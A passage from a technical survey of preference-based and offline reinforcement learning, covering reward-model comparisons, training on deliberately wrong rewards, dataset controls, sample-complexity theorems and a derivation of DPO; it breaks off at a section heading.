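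Classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, including when both used the same type of network. With 40,000 comparisons and error rates from 5% to 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less as errors became more common. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of judgements were wrong. When Sun and colleagues kept the judges' reliability fixed and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, classifiers consistently did better.

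The error rate in human judgements may well be above that 10% threshold. The rough calculation for InstructGPT's labellers implied that each picked the worse response about 16% of the time. But real mistakes may follow a different pattern from simulated ones. Sun and colleagues also used one default configuration for each type of model, so tuning might change the result. They don't identify why errors affect classifiers less.

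Choosing the best of 500 responses also tests only order consistency, because the spacing of the rewards doesn't affect which response scores highest. These experiments therefore support using classifiers to select responses, but they don't show how well the logits would work in a task with gambles, long episodes or a KL penalty.

Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. If two answers to the same prompt are almost equally good, the judge's choice is close to random. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so a judge who can compare them should make fewer mistakes. In the experiments, these comparisons produced better reward models of both kinds. The gain over same-prompt comparisons was largest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, and small when they were the best and the worst.

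Comparing responses across prompts also changes what a binary label means. If an easy prompt has only excellent answers and a difficult one has only poor answers, comparisons within each prompt still produce equal numbers of winners and losers, so the labels can't show that the easy prompt's answers are better. Comparisons across prompts can show this because every response is compared with the same pool. The simulated judge could make these comparisons easily because it had a score for every response, but a person might struggle to say whether a good poem is better than a correct tax calculation.

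## How much of the result is due to the reward labels?

On several simulated-robot datasets, binary labels worked about as well as true rewards, although many of the labels must have been wrong. Perhaps the labels still contained enough information to train on, or perhaps the algorithm would have done well with almost any labels.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the true reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative.

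### Training on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues used five offline algorithms: IQL, CQL, the Decision Transformer, and two that are provably pessimistic, ATAC and PSPI. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, mostly on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World robot-arm datasets. The table gives D4RL scores for ATAC and IQL. The imitation policy copies recorded actions and uses no rewards.

| Dataset (imitation score) | Algorithm | True | True, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
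|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium (53.3) | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay (26.7) | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert (103.0) | ATAC | 105.9 | 108.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| | IQL | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium (42.2) | ATAC | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
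| | IQL | 50.0 | – | 39.3 | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert (67.9) | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| | IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |

The Hopper's true reward is higher when it stays upright and moves forward, so the negated reward penalises both. Yet on Hopper medium, ATAC scored higher with the negated reward than with the true one, and far higher than imitation.

If every reward is zero, IQL becomes ordinary imitation, because *Q* and *V* are zero everywhere and every recorded action gets the same weight. As expected, its scores with zero rewards were close to the imitation scores on Hopper medium and Walker2d medium-expert, although it fell short of imitation on some other datasets.

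Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data, and this removal lowered some of the scores in the table. Even with the true reward, it cut IQL's score on Hopper medium-replay from 61.0 to 6.1, so IQL's low scores there with wrong rewards don't show that it needs good labels. Similarly, CQL scored 2.0 on Walker2d medium with zero rewards, but it scored just 2.1 with true rewards after the removal. ATAC was much less affected, so its results are easier to interpret.

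Li and colleagues used the true score to tune up to two settings of each algorithm, except the Decision Transformer, separately for every dataset and type of reward. Someone who had only wrong labels couldn't do this. The final results came from new random seeds, so lucky runs during tuning didn't inflate them.

### Why staying inside the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The dataset contains 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route into the lava. An episode stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until step 20.

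The imitation policy copies the most common route, walks into the lava and earns −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI earns 0.92, the highest possible return, whether it trains on true, zero, random or negated rewards.

PEVI computes values backwards from the last step. If the recording has no action for a state at a particular time, PEVI gives that state a value lower than any return the agent could earn. Suppose this value is −20, and ignore the small rewards for ordinary steps. Under the negated reward, touching lava earns 1, but the recording stops there, so the route is worth 1 − 20 = −19. Reaching the key earns −1, and the recording continues to the end with no further reward, so that route is worth −1. PEVI's policy therefore goes to the key, even though touching lava has the higher reward label.

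Every action on the way to the lava is common in the data, but PEVI avoids the route because its value estimates account for the later point where the data run out. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

Something similar happens with the Hopper, whose episodes end when it falls. In the Hopper medium dataset, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The recorded episodes last 457 steps on average, but ATAC's policy lasted 999.7 out of 1,000 steps after training on zero rewards, and 808 after training on true rewards. To stay close to the recorded data, the robot has to keep hopping, which also moves it forward.

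Negative rewards at every step would normally encourage a robot to fall over immediately, as a badly chosen constant shift would. Li and colleagues removed the falls from the data so that the agent could not fall without leaving the data.

HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so reaching the end of one is no sign of skill. On HalfCheetah medium, agents trained with wrong rewards scored, at best, about the same as imitation. On the medium-expert data, an agent can stay within the data by running at either a mediocre or an expert level. ATAC's score there fell from 91.5 with true rewards to 46.4 with zero rewards.

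### Positive data bias

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of finding the policy with the highest labelled reward among those that stay inside the data. The proof covers ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not IQL or CQL. The proof requires that the data cover the best policy and that the algorithm can find a policy that stays inside the data.

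A dataset has a positive bias for a set of possible rewards if the solution to this constrained problem earns nearly the highest true return whichever of those rewards we use as labels. The bias is stronger when the largest shortfall in true return across those rewards is smaller. For example, if an optimal policy generated all the data, a policy can stay within the data only by behaving optimally, so the solution is optimal whatever the labels are.

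In practice, Li and colleagues estimate the bias by dividing the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the lowest score obtained with the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give an estimate of about 12 for Hopper medium but only 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert.

The bias can depend on how researchers record success. In their Meta-World experiments, Li and colleagues treated the goal as a terminal state, so a successful trajectory counted as staying within the data forever, while a failed one ended after 500 steps. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for imitation. The original Meta-World environment doesn't end an episode at the goal, so all trajectories have the same length and the data generally lack this bias.

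### Which datasets depend on the reward?

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, had already found that many D4RL datasets were poor tests of reward learning. They replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward, then trained four offline algorithms. The table gives returns for one of them, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The last column is from the 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, which reports the same returns.

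| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D U-maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 87% |
| Maze2D medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86% |
| Traffic merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 58% |
| Kitchen complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25% |
| HalfCheetah random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | 11% |
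| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | 2.5% |
| Hopper medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 0% |

Shin and colleagues calculated the degradation as the gap between the true-reward score and the best uninformative baseline, divided by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst one. The baselines also include a score that appears to come from a random policy. The 2021 paper divided by the true-reward score instead. That score was close to zero for HalfCheetah random, so the degradation came out at 539%.

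Both papers recommend the first five datasets in the table for testing preference learning. The evidence is strong for the two mazes and the traffic task. It is weaker for HalfCheetah random, which only just reaches the 2023 threshold of 20%, and for Kitchen complete, where the rounded scores for true and zero rewards are the same.

A dataset's sensitivity to the reward labels also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, AWR's return fell little without the reward, but even with it the return was much lower than on the medium data. In Li and colleagues' results on the same dataset, setting the rewards to zero lowered IQL's score from 94.8 to 56.5 but raised CQL's from 75.2 to 81.2. Even a dataset on a published list of suitable ones therefore needs to be tested with the algorithm in use.

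Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that use the same recordings to teach different behaviours. In one, a cart carries a hinged pole, and the data are 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps each. One set of preferences favoured balancing the pole, another spinning it clockwise, and a third spinning it anticlockwise. On average, the trained policies balanced the pole for 111 steps, compared with 23 in the data. They spun it clockwise for 128 steps, compared with 71, and anticlockwise for 190, compared with 72. An algorithm that ignored the labels couldn't have learned all three behaviours, so this is good evidence that the preferences mattered.

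### Controls for preference experiments

A high score on a biased dataset doesn't show that the result is due to the reward labels. A researcher can test this by changing the labels and keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

| Control | How to run it | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant labels | Give every step the same label | Imitation or survival is enough |
| Shuffled labels | Toss a coin to choose the winner of each pair | The outcomes of the comparisons hardly matter |
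| Reversed labels | Swap the winner and loser of every pair | The data determine the behaviour, whatever the judge wants |

Constant labels give the baseline that preference learning has to beat. In tasks where episodes can end early, the choice of constant may matter, so it makes sense to try more than one. Shuffling the labels preserves their number and size but removes their information. Reversed labels are the harshest test because they contain as much information as the correct ones but reward the opposite behavior.

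One way to measure the labels' contribution is the share of the possible improvement that they achieve:

$$\frac{J_{\text{labels}}-J_{\text{constant}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{constant}}}$$

where *J* is the score after each kind of training. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, IQL scores 56.5 with zero rewards and 94.8 with true ones. A preference method that scored 85 with IQL would have 90% of the true-reward score, but only 74% of the possible improvement. On Hopper medium, the whole gap is 4.3 points, so the dataset can hardly distinguish good labels from useless ones when the algorithm is IQL.

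The D4RL scores for binary reward labelling also need careful interpretation. Its score of 109.9 on Walker2d medium-expert is close to the 106.2 that IQL achieved with zero rewards. Its 75.9 on HalfCheetah medium is better evidence that the labels helped, because it is well above anything Li and colleagues achieved with wrong rewards. Only a run of the same algorithm with constant labels would show how much of either score is due to the labels.

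### What recent preference papers tested

Some researchers have responded by changing the datasets. Choi and colleagues built new ones from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, because training on D4RL could produce good policies even with wrong rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses their Meta-World data for the same reason.

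Yang and colleagues also avoided D4RL's locomotion data in their 2026 work on FB-PbRL. They ran something close to a constant-label control by setting the weight of the preference loss to zero, and the method did better at every positive weight on both tasks tested. With preferences, and using the same recordings for both directions, the simulated cheetah earned average returns of 920 for walking forwards and 983 for walking backwards. As with the cart and pole, no single policy could do both. Their main experiments flip up to 20% of the preferences, but don't shuffle them or reverse them all.

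Flipping some of the labels is a common test of robustness, but it is a weaker test than these controls. With binary labels, flipping 20% of the outcomes shrinks the average label to 60% of its original size, and flipping 40% shrinks it to 20%. Flipping 50% leaves no information, as in the shuffled control, and flipping 100% is full reversal. If performance is stable at 20%, the method may handle label errors well, or it may not depend on the labels at all.

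Rajaram and colleagues went up to 40% on D4RL data, where every method performed worse, so the labels evidently had some effect. They also measured the correlation between the inferred and true rewards, which is useful because it tests the labels before an offline algorithm can compensate for their errors.

Recent papers still use D4RL's locomotion data. *PrefMoE* (2026) tests the medium-expert and medium-replay datasets for all three robots, along with AntMaze and Meta-World tasks. It compares its reward model with a plain one, a transformer-based one and a method that filters out doubtful judgements. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses medium-expert and medium-replay data, and a program supplies most of the judgements. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*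 (2025), which introduced DPR, also uses the locomotion data.

Comparing reward models in this way can show which is better on a given dataset, because they all benefit equally from any bias in the data. But it can't show how much of the score depends on having preferences at all. For Hopper and Walker2d, the medium-replay data are probably more informative on that question than the medium-expert data, because they contain more varied behaviour and pessimism alone is less likely to favour the good behaviour.

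### When robustness helps and when it hurts

Someone who just wants a working robot may not care whether its success comes from the labels or the data. Human judgements contain mistakes, so a method that works even with bad labels is useful. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias.

They also used this property to train safer policies. They deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets and ran ATAC without giving it any safety information. The policies stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised algorithm on each task. But on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's safety costs were about three to six times the limit.

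An algorithm that ignores wrong labels may also ignore correct ones. If the robot always walks forwards in the data and a user wants it to walk backwards, a pessimistic algorithm will keep it walking forwards however clearly the user states the preference. More varied data would make the user's preference easier to follow, but also make mistakes in the labels more harmful.

The data can also be biased against the intended behaviour. Suppose that recordings of a robot stop as soon as it finishes a job, without marking the job as complete, while failed attempts run until time is up. A strongly pessimistic algorithm would treat finishing as leaving the data, so it would learn to wander around until time is up. Li and colleagues warn that with such a bias, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. Similarly, if the recorded decisions reflect social prejudice, they warn that relabelling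 them with a fairer reward may not be enough to correct the policy.

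## Does learning from preferences need more data than learning from rewards?

A comparison of two trajectories contains less information than their returns, because the returns determine which trajectory is better but can't be recovered from the comparison. One would therefore expect learning from comparisons to need more data. Theorists have found that the increase is often manageable for the usual goal, a high sum of rewards, though it depends heavily on how consistent the judges are. For some other goals, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the trajectories.

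### Running a reward-based algorithm on comparisons

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes an interface that lets an ordinary reward-based algorithm learn from comparisons. The interface starts with one fixed trajectory τ₀, produced by a random policy, and a set of reward functions that might be the true one. The algorithm then acts in the environment as usual. When it needs a reward for a new trajectory τ, the interface checks whether the remaining reward functions roughly agree on the difference in return between τ and τ₀. If they do, it supplies that difference as the reward label without requesting any comparisons. If they don't, it requests *m* comparisons of τ with τ₀, converts the share that τ wins into a difference in return, and discards the reward functions that fit badly.

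If τ wins 73 of 100 comparisons against τ₀, for example, the Bradley-Terry model gives a difference in return of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. All the labels are relative to τ₀, but this is harmless because it shifts every return by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in the labels. The number of comparisons grows as *d*²/(α²*g*²), where *d* measures how many surprising examples a learner can meet before it has identified the reward function, *g* is the largest label error the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in return into chances of winning. The number of episodes doesn't appear in this formula, so an algorithm that needs millions of episodes doesn't necessarily need millions of comparisons.

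The proof assumes the *m* answers about a pair are independent. One person asked the same question 100 times will probably give much the same answer each time, so in practice the interface would need many judges.

Part of the proof uses binary reward labels. To make any algorithm tolerate small errors, Wang and colleagues replace each reward *r* with a random label, 2*H* with probability 1/2 + *r*/(4*H*) and −2*H* otherwise, where *H* is the number of steps in a trajectory. The average label is exactly *r*, and a small error in *r* hardly changes the probabilities. Labels with two values can therefore be enough to learn from if their average equals the reward. In binary reward labelling, the average reflects a clip's chance of winning instead of its return, so it can mislead an agent about gambles.

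### What comparisons can't settle

Two impossibility results limit what the interface can do. The first applies when the learner doesn't know the curve relating returns to choices. Suppose the best of three outcomes beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues give two curves that fit these figures, each with its own rewards. The last column shows the value of a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.61 and the worst with probability 0.39.

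| Curve | Best | Middle | Worst | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Alternative | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.005 |

Under the first curve, the agent should choose the middle outcome, and under the second it should gamble. No number of comparisons among these outcomes can show which is right. (The published proof has the two probabilities the other way round, which makes the gamble worse under both curves, but the result holds with the values used here.)

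The second result is about a judge who never makes a mistake, and whose preferences therefore reveal only the order of the outcomes. As in the earlier example with returns of 0, 2 and 6, the order alone doesn't determine whether a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better than getting the middle one for sure.

People's preferences may not fit any reward function, since someone can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Wang and colleagues handle preferences that depend only on how an episode ends by running two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. After each pair of episodes, the copy whose episode is preferred receives a reward of 1 at the last step, and the other receives 0. If the algorithm can handle rewards that change between episodes, the copies approach a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. This resembles binary reward labelling,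 except that the opponent improves along with the learner.

All of these methods need interaction with the environment because the learner generates new trajectories, which are then judged. This is impossible with only a recorded dataset.

### Why the best guess can fail

Fitting the most likely reward function to a fixed dataset and choosing the actions it scores highest can fail, however large the dataset is. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a problem with four actions in which this greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons *n* above 1. The loss of a pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

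Having too little data on an option can cause such a failure, as with the slot machines earlier. Suppose A has beaten B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and C has beaten A in the only comparison between them. The most likely rewards put A about 1 above B, and C as far above A as the model allows, so the greedy policy chooses C. But if C is actually 1 worse than A, it would still win a single comparison with A 27% of the time. More comparisons of A with B wouldn't correct the mistake.

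The pessimistic version keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well and scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them. The 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from about 0.86 to 1.14, but one comparison sets no useful lower limit on C's reward, so the pessimistic learner chooses A.

These values must be relative to a reference, such as B, because comparisons don't reveal absolute rewards. Without a reference, the learner would be hopelessly unsure about A as well as C. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common type of response in the data as the reference, since this usually makes the other responses easier to assess.

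If the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of known features, the comparisons have to cover the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference, but they needn't include the best response itself. For example, if people have compared polite answers with rude ones and correct answers with incorrect ones, the model can estimate the reward for an answer that is both polite and correct. This estimate relies on the assumption that the effects of the two qualities on the reward add up.

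Zhu and colleagues suggest CQL, IQL or a penalty for deviating from the reference policy as practical substitutes when the reward model is a neural network. These are only rough substitutes, since CQL and IQL don't guard against wrong reward labels on recorded actions.

The same work also shows that splitting a ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, leads to the right reward with enough data, but that fitting the whole ranking at once uses large datasets more efficiently.

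### Does the file need whole good trajectories?

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to long trajectories and to more flexible reward models. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps the set 𝓡 of reward functions that explain the comparisons almost as well as the best one does. It then chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\left(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\right)$$

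where *J*(π; *r*) is the expected return of policy π under reward *r*, and μ_ref is a reference distribution of trajectories, usually taken from the data. The exact optimisation is too hard to compute in general, so Zhan and colleagues also propose an approximate version.

FREEHAND can match any policy whose whole trajectories the dataset covers. A sufficient condition is that every trajectory the target policy produces is reasonably common in the dataset, relative to how often the policy produces it. This can be far more demanding than covering single steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, the recorded policy chooses at random, and the target policy always chooses the right action. The target policy is twice as likely as the recorded policy to choose the right action at any one step, but 1,048,576 times as likely to choose it at all 20.

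Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that this kind of coverage is necessary in their setting. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* concludes from their work that offline learning is strictly harder with preferences than with rewards, since step-by-step coverage is enough when the learner sees rewards.

That conclusion depends on the assumptions. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Ren and Xie prove a guarantee for comparisons that needs only step-by-step coverage. They assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, whereas Zhan and colleagues let the reward be any function of the whole trajectory. Ren and Xie also assume that all trajectories come from a single policy that chooses each action based only on the current state.

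It matters that the data come from a single policy. Suppose a task has two steps with actions L and R at each, and the state doesn't record the first action. Half of the dataset comes from a policy that always plays L then R, and the other half from one that always plays R then L. Each action appears half the time at each step, so the step-by-step ratio is again 2. But both recorded sequences return 1 whether L earns 1 and R earns 0 or the reverse. The best sequence is LL in the first case and RR in the second, and even exact returns for the recorded sequences couldn't distinguish the two cases. A single policy that chose at random at each step would also produce LL and RR, and comparing those would show which action earns the reward. Many real datasets mix several policies, so a researcher can't assume this condition holds.

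For a language model that writes token by token, the two kinds of coverage are the same. The state includes all the earlier text, so the final state and action together make up the whole response. Ren and Xie note that weaker conditions are possible, in which the data only have to cover the differences that the chosen models can express.

### The cost of one score per trajectory

Ren and Xie begin with a simpler kind of feedback, a noisy score for each trajectory whose average equals the return. Step rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and *H*. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits step rewards *r* and a value function *Q* together. In each round, it takes the current policy π and finds the *r* and *Q* that minimise the average over the data of

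$$\sum_h\left[Q_h(s_h,\pi)-Q_h(s_h,a_h)\right]+\beta\cdot\text{inconsistency}(Q,r)+\beta\left(Y-\sum_h r_h(s_h,a_h)\right)^2$$

The first term is the current policy's estimated advantage over the recorded actions, so minimising it gives the most pessimistic estimate the data allow. The second term penalises a *Q* that differs from the current reward plus the value of the next state. The third requires the step rewards to add up to roughly the recorded score *Y*. OPAC then raises the probability of actions with high *Q* and repeats the process. After *K* rounds, it picks one of the *K* resulting policies at random for each episode.

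Unlike the usual pipeline, OPAC re-evaluates the rewards for each new policy, so an action can't score well merely because one of several plausible reward functions gives it too high a reward.

If the models can represent the true rewards and values, and *K* is at least *n*, the policy's shortfall from the best possible return is at most on the order of

$$H^2\sqrt{C/n}$$

where *n* is the number of trajectories. The coverage coefficient *C* is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the best policy reaches a state and takes an action and how often the recorded policy does. To get within ε of the best return, OPAC therefore needs on the order of *H*⁴*C*/ε² trajectories. Ren and Xie also prove that, when *C* is a small constant, no algorithm can improve on *H*⁴/ε² in general, apart from constants and logarithms. With a reward at every step, the corresponding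 lower bound is *H*³/ε².

For *H* = 20 and ε = 1, which is 5% of the highest possible return, the two expressions give:

| Feedback | Trajectories | Numbers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step (*H*³/ε²) | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| One score per trajectory (*H*⁴/ε²) | 160,000 | 160,000 |

With *H* = 20, the extra factor of *H* means 20 times as many trajectories. But step rewards require 20 labels per trajectory, so the total number of labels is the same. If scoring a whole trajectory takes as much work as scoring one step, scoring trajectories saves the judges no work and requires recording 20 times as much behaviour. These figures show only how the requirement grows. They aren't suitable for planning a dataset, because the constant in the proven lower bound is about one in a million.

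The proof of the lower bound uses a chain of *H* steps with two actions at each. The policy that collected the data chooses actions at random, and each trajectory's score is either 0 or *H*, so it acts as a binary label for the whole trajectory. Suppose *H* is 20, and the better action earns 0.55 at each step while the worse one earns 0.45. A trajectory that always takes the better action has a return of 11 and gets a score of 20 with 55% probability. Taking the worse action once lowers the return to 10.9 and the probability to 54.5%. If the learner instead saw a random reward of 0 or 1 at each step, taking the worse action would lower the probability of a reward of 1 at that step from 55% to 45%.

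The number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so on this chain a single score needs roughly 400 times as many trajectories, not 20. The *H*³ bound must come from a different environment, where learning is harder even with step rewards. Noise in the scores also matters a great deal, because if each score were the exact return, a few dozen varied trajectories would be enough to identify the better action at every step.

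### From scores to comparisons

When OPAC learns from comparisons instead of scores, only the third term of its objective changes: it becomes the Bradley-Terry loss. The leading term in the guarantee is still *H*²√(*C*/*n*), multiplied by a constant.

This is because a reward function with nearly the lowest possible loss must accurately predict the differences in return between recorded trajectories. Ren and Xie show that this accuracy carries over to the best policy's trajectories with an increase in error that depends on *H* and *C*, as it does with scores.

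The constant depends on how consistent the judge is. Let *k* multiply the difference in returns in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a larger *k* describes a more consistent judge. Ren and Xie define

$$\alpha=\frac{k^2}{2}\min_{|w|\le H}\sigma(kw)\left(1-\sigma(kw)\right)$$

and the number of comparisons that their bound requires is multiplied by roughly 1 + 1/α. For *H* = 20, this gives:

| *k* | Chance that a return higher by 1 wins | 1/α |
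|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 81,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 176,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 970 million |

When *k* is very small, the judge's answers are almost random. When *k* is large and the returns are far apart, the judge nearly always picks the better trajectory, so its answers are nearly the same for a lead of 10 as for a lead of 15. This is a milder form of the problem with the perfect judge. Because 1/α grows exponentially with *kH*, the extra data needed to learn from comparisons is "constant" only if *k* and *H* stay fixed.

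The results of Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues share a weakness because both depend on the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The huge numbers are worst cases, which occur when one trajectory in a pair earns nothing and the other earns the maximum. If no two returns could differ by more than 2 under any plausible reward function, 1/α would be only 19 for *k* = 1. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a more local measure of the slope could replace the worst case. The dependence on slope is also a practical reason to include comparisons between fairly similar trajectories, because lopsided comparisons provide little information about the size of a difference.

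### When every step has to succeed

So far the goal has been a high sum of rewards, so a trajectory with 19 good steps out of 20 is nearly as good as a perfect one. In some tasks, however, one failed step makes the whole trajectory a failure. Ren and Xie model this by giving each step a reward of 0 or 1 and multiplying the rewards instead of adding them, so a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise.

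Their example works like a combination lock. There are *H* steps with two actions at each, one of which is right, and the recorded policy chooses at random. The file records only whether the whole combination was correct. A failed attempt rules out one combination out of 2^*H* but doesn't show which steps were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that, for some combination, any offline learner's expected shortfall is at least

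$$\frac14\left(1-n\cdot 2^{1-H}\right)$$

With 20 steps, even 262,144 trajectories leave a shortfall of at least 1/8. Comparisons wouldn't help, because nearly every pair would contain two failures.

The step-by-step coverage ratio in this example is only 2, as it was in the chain. If the score were the number of correct steps, every attempt would provide some evidence about every step. If the dataset marked each step right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the whole combination, because when one of the two actions at a step is wrong, the other is right.

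A single success mark at the end doesn't always make a task this hard. If a robot earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 everywhere else, its return is still a sum of per-step rewards, and the final state shows whether it succeeded. Adding "no mistakes so far" to the state would turn the lock into a task of this kind, but a random policy would almost never reach the last step without a mistake, so the difficulty would appear as poor coverage, with an enormous *C*.

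The quality of the recorded policy also matters. If it chose the right action 95% of the time at each step, 36% of its trajectories would open the lock, and the learner could copy one of them. Ren and Xie also identify less extreme goals for which the required data grow only polynomially with *H*. The main condition is that different step rewards lead to clearly different outcomes on the recorded trajectories. The lock doesn't meet this condition because almost every outcome is 0.

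## How do methods that skip the reward model relate to reward-based reinforcement learning?

Some methods train a policy or a value function directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Most of them still define a reward function implicitly, because it can be calculated from the trained policy or value function. Several theorems use this fact to show that these methods have the same solution as a reward-based method. But the theorems describe the best possible fit, often to unlimited data, and training in practice can produce a quite different result.

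### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal for language models, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy. For a prompt *x*, they look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first step is to solve this problem exactly. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so we can collect everything under one average and rewrite the objective as

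$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of π_ref(*y*|*x*)e^(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) over all possible responses. The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*.

The second step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

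$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward is now a scaled log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is infeasible to compute for a language model because it sums over every possible response.

Fortunately, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

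$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. This is equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model whose reward is computed from the language model itself.

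The table shows the calculation for three responses with β = 1. Here *Z* is 4.24 and its logarithm is 1.45.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 | 0.697 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.256 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | −1.45 |

Each implicit reward is 1.45 below the true reward, so the differences between implicit rewards equal the differences between true rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function equals some policy's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term changes neither the comparisons between responses nor the best policy.

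The derivation assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the language model can represent π*. Training must also reach the lowest possible loss, and the comparisons must cover the possible responses well enough to determine a single policy. This last assumption is the least realistic, as the earlier example of the unjudged response C showed.

In the first experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO outperformed PPO. When writing positive film reviews, it earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods maximise the same objective, so PPO must have been optimising it poorly. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The later experiments on fresh responses were less favourable to offline DPO.

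### When preferences look certain

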